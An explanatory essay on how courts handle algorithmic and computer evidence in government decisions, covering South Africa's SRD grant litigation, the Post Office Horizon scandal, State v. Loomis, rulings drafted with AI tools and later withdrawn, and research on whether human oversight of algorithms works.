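South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no income. They have to apply online, and software checks their bank accounts and several government databases. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral. The software treats the deposits as income and rejects the application. One database also accounted for 2.1 million rejections in the scheme's first weeks in 2020, and the grant agency later said up to 85% of these may have been mistaken, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*.

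In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the online-only system was irrational and that the bank and database checks were unlawful. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026) quotes his finding that officials stayed within budget by using procedural barriers to keep eligible people from getting the grant. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that he also criticised the appeals process for repeating the same checks. The organisations that brought the case say that 33% of database results were wrong and that 99% of appeals failed. The failure rate doesn't prove that those appeals deserved to succeed, but checking the same database again won't reveal that a record is out of date.

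The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury said expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and that judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The court reserved its judgment, so Twala's findings could still be overturned. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the government has since said it can't complete its wider policy on income support until the court rules.

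The judge's ruling didn't depend on anyone explaining the software. As with Robodebt, people could understand the checks, and the dispute was about whether the government could lawfully use them.

| Ruling | Explain the model? | Explain the person's result? | What else the court required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, 2017 | No | Only enough for the teacher to check her score | A fair hearing, which the district could provide by no longer relying on the score |
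| France, 2018 | Its main features | Yes, in detail | An appeal that doesn't rest on the algorithm alone |
| Bridges, 2020 | No | No | Enquiries about bias and clear limits on use |
| SCHUFA, 2023 | Left open | Left open | Limits on automated decisions apply to a score that others rely on heavily |
| Dun & Bradstreet, 2025 | Not the formula itself | Yes | A regulator or court rules on trade secrets |
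| South Africa, 2025 (under appeal) | No | No | In-person applications and lawful checks of income |

Even a careful judge can miss a fault that the software keeps out of the case file. US disability examiners must use a program that leads them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation of each decision. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that if the screens omit a line of reasoning that the law allows, the explanation will too, and a judge will have no reason to ask about it. His clearest example is a US immigration agency that removed "release" from the recommendations its detention software could make. One study he cites estimated that this cut releases by half. A judge who reviews a decision made with such software should ask which options it offered the official.

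### Who has to prove that the computer was wrong?

*Bridges* made the police responsible for investigating possible bias. When a computer record is used as evidence, however, English courts start by presuming that the computer was working properly. If the other side produces some evidence that it wasn't, the party relying on the record must prove that it was.

Criminal courts used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could use a computer record only if they showed that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought that this was impractical and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999.

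The Post Office was then installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When a branch had less money than Horizon recorded, the Post Office held the person running the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. To rebut the presumption, defendants needed evidence of a fault, but the error logs belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. Without that evidence, defendants struggled to persuade courts that they needed the logs.

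In December 2019, in a civil case brought by 555 people, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

A computer system that is nearly always right can still produce poor evidence against a defendant. Suppose an accounting system gets 9,999 of every 10,000 monthly branch accounts right. With 12,000 branches, it produces 144,000 accounts a year, of which about 14 show a false shortfall. If there are also 30 real thefts a year, nearly a third of the shortfalls are false (14 out of 44). The court sees only the branches with shortfalls, so the system's overall reliability is a poor guide to whether any one defendant's shortfall is real.

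Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. It proposed to focus on evidence that software generates and leave out routine material such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The presumption was still in force at the end of 2025. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (Paul Marshall and colleagues, 2021) suggests instead that anyone who relies on a computer record should first disclose the system's known bugs, audits and changes. If these raise real doubts, that party should then have to prove that the record is reliable. This would be fairer to defendants without requiring an expert witness for routine records such as till receipts.

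A learned model can be wrong even when the computer is working properly. The benefits software adds 0.08 to the score whenever the surname is foreign, as its weights require. If a court applies the presumption to such a score, it should presume only that the software did the arithmetic correctly. The agency should still have to show with test results whether the score is good evidence of fraud.

### Risk scores in sentencing

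Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned this rating when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

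Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret, and that a score based on data about groups denied him an individual sentence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments because Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court also ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes the score must carry warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups, and that studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

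The decision is hard to reconcile with the Houston ruling, which came ten months later and mentioned *Loomis* only in a footnote. Loomis could check his inputs but not the calculation, and Smith would not accept that limit when a teacher's job was at stake. The courts distinguished the cases partly by how much the score mattered. Houston's school district had named low scores as a reason for dismissal, whereas the Wisconsin judge said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, which is hard even for him to verify. The warnings aren't much help either, since a judge who learns that a score may be too high for minority offenders still doesn't know how much to subtract.

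Studies of courts show that judges often depart from risk scores, and not always for the better. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined Kentucky, which made judges consider a risk score before deciding whether to release someone awaiting trial. Releases rose slightly, but the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of lenient bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that scores influenced sentences, but judges were more lenient towards young defendants than the scores suggested. This may have been deliberate, because youth can make an offender less blameworthy even though it raises the risk of reoffending.

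Judges' overrides vary greatly in quality. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, studied bail decisions and estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Such estimates need assumptions, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by giving a judge the risk score in some cases and withholding it in others. Providing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions.

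### Rulings drafted with AI

In England and Wales, judges who use generative AI are personally responsible for everything issued in their name, under judicial guidance updated in October 2025. The guidance says AI may be useful for tasks such as summarising text but advises against using it for legal research that the judge can't verify. Interim guidance issued by the US federal courts in July 2025 warns judges not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and holds users accountable for work they do with it.

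That same month, two US federal judges had to withdraw rulings. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out its invented quotations and misdescriptions of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The original order named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law. In October 2025, answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual checks were complete.

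Lawyers found these errors within weeks because they could look up the quotations and compare the order with the case file. The judges could then withdraw the rulings and change their procedures. A person flagged by a secret risk score has no similar records to check and often has no lawyer.

### What a human signature secures

Many laws and policies address concerns about automated decisions by requiring a person to approve them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that most wrongly assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. People are generally bad at this. They accept some faulty advice, reject some good advice and can introduce biases of their own. Green thinks the policies therefore do harm, because they make it easier to adopt a flawed system and let its developer and the agency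 shift blame to the person who approves the output. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable and that there is evidence the proposed oversight works, and then to let the public review its justification.

Some courts were equally sceptical of human review. Houston's school district argued that a hearing officer could disregard a teacher's score. Judge Smith replied that this "beggars belief" when the district used the score to define ineffective teachers. The South Wales Police pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone was stopped. The Court of Appeal answered that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, and that the police could not learn from this check whether the software was biased.

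Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person can also give reasons, treat those affected with dignity or slow down a process that would otherwise move too fast. A judge who listens to a defendant may therefore be worth having even if the judge predicts reoffending no better than a formula. But an agency has to decide which of these jobs it wants done and design the role to fit. An official who signs 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is too little time to do any of these jobs well.

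Sarah Sterz and colleagues respond more directly to the claim that oversight fails, arguing in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that it can work if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, enough information about the system and the case, sufficient self-control and the right intentions. This fits what happened in Allegheny County, where staff had enough information to correct some of the tool's wrong scores, while Dutch benefit officials did not know the reasons for the scores they received.

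Green's critique is therefore strongest against policies that require only a signature. A signature helps a court by identifying someone who can be asked to justify the decision. But the person who signs may be the one least able to explain the score, and may end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. An agency relying on human review can test it by slipping files with known errors into officials' ordinary work. If officials correct 80 of 100 wrong flags and seldom overturn right ones, the agency has reasonable evidence that the review works. If they correct only 10, a judge shouldn't accept their signatures as proof that anyone properly considered the woman's case.
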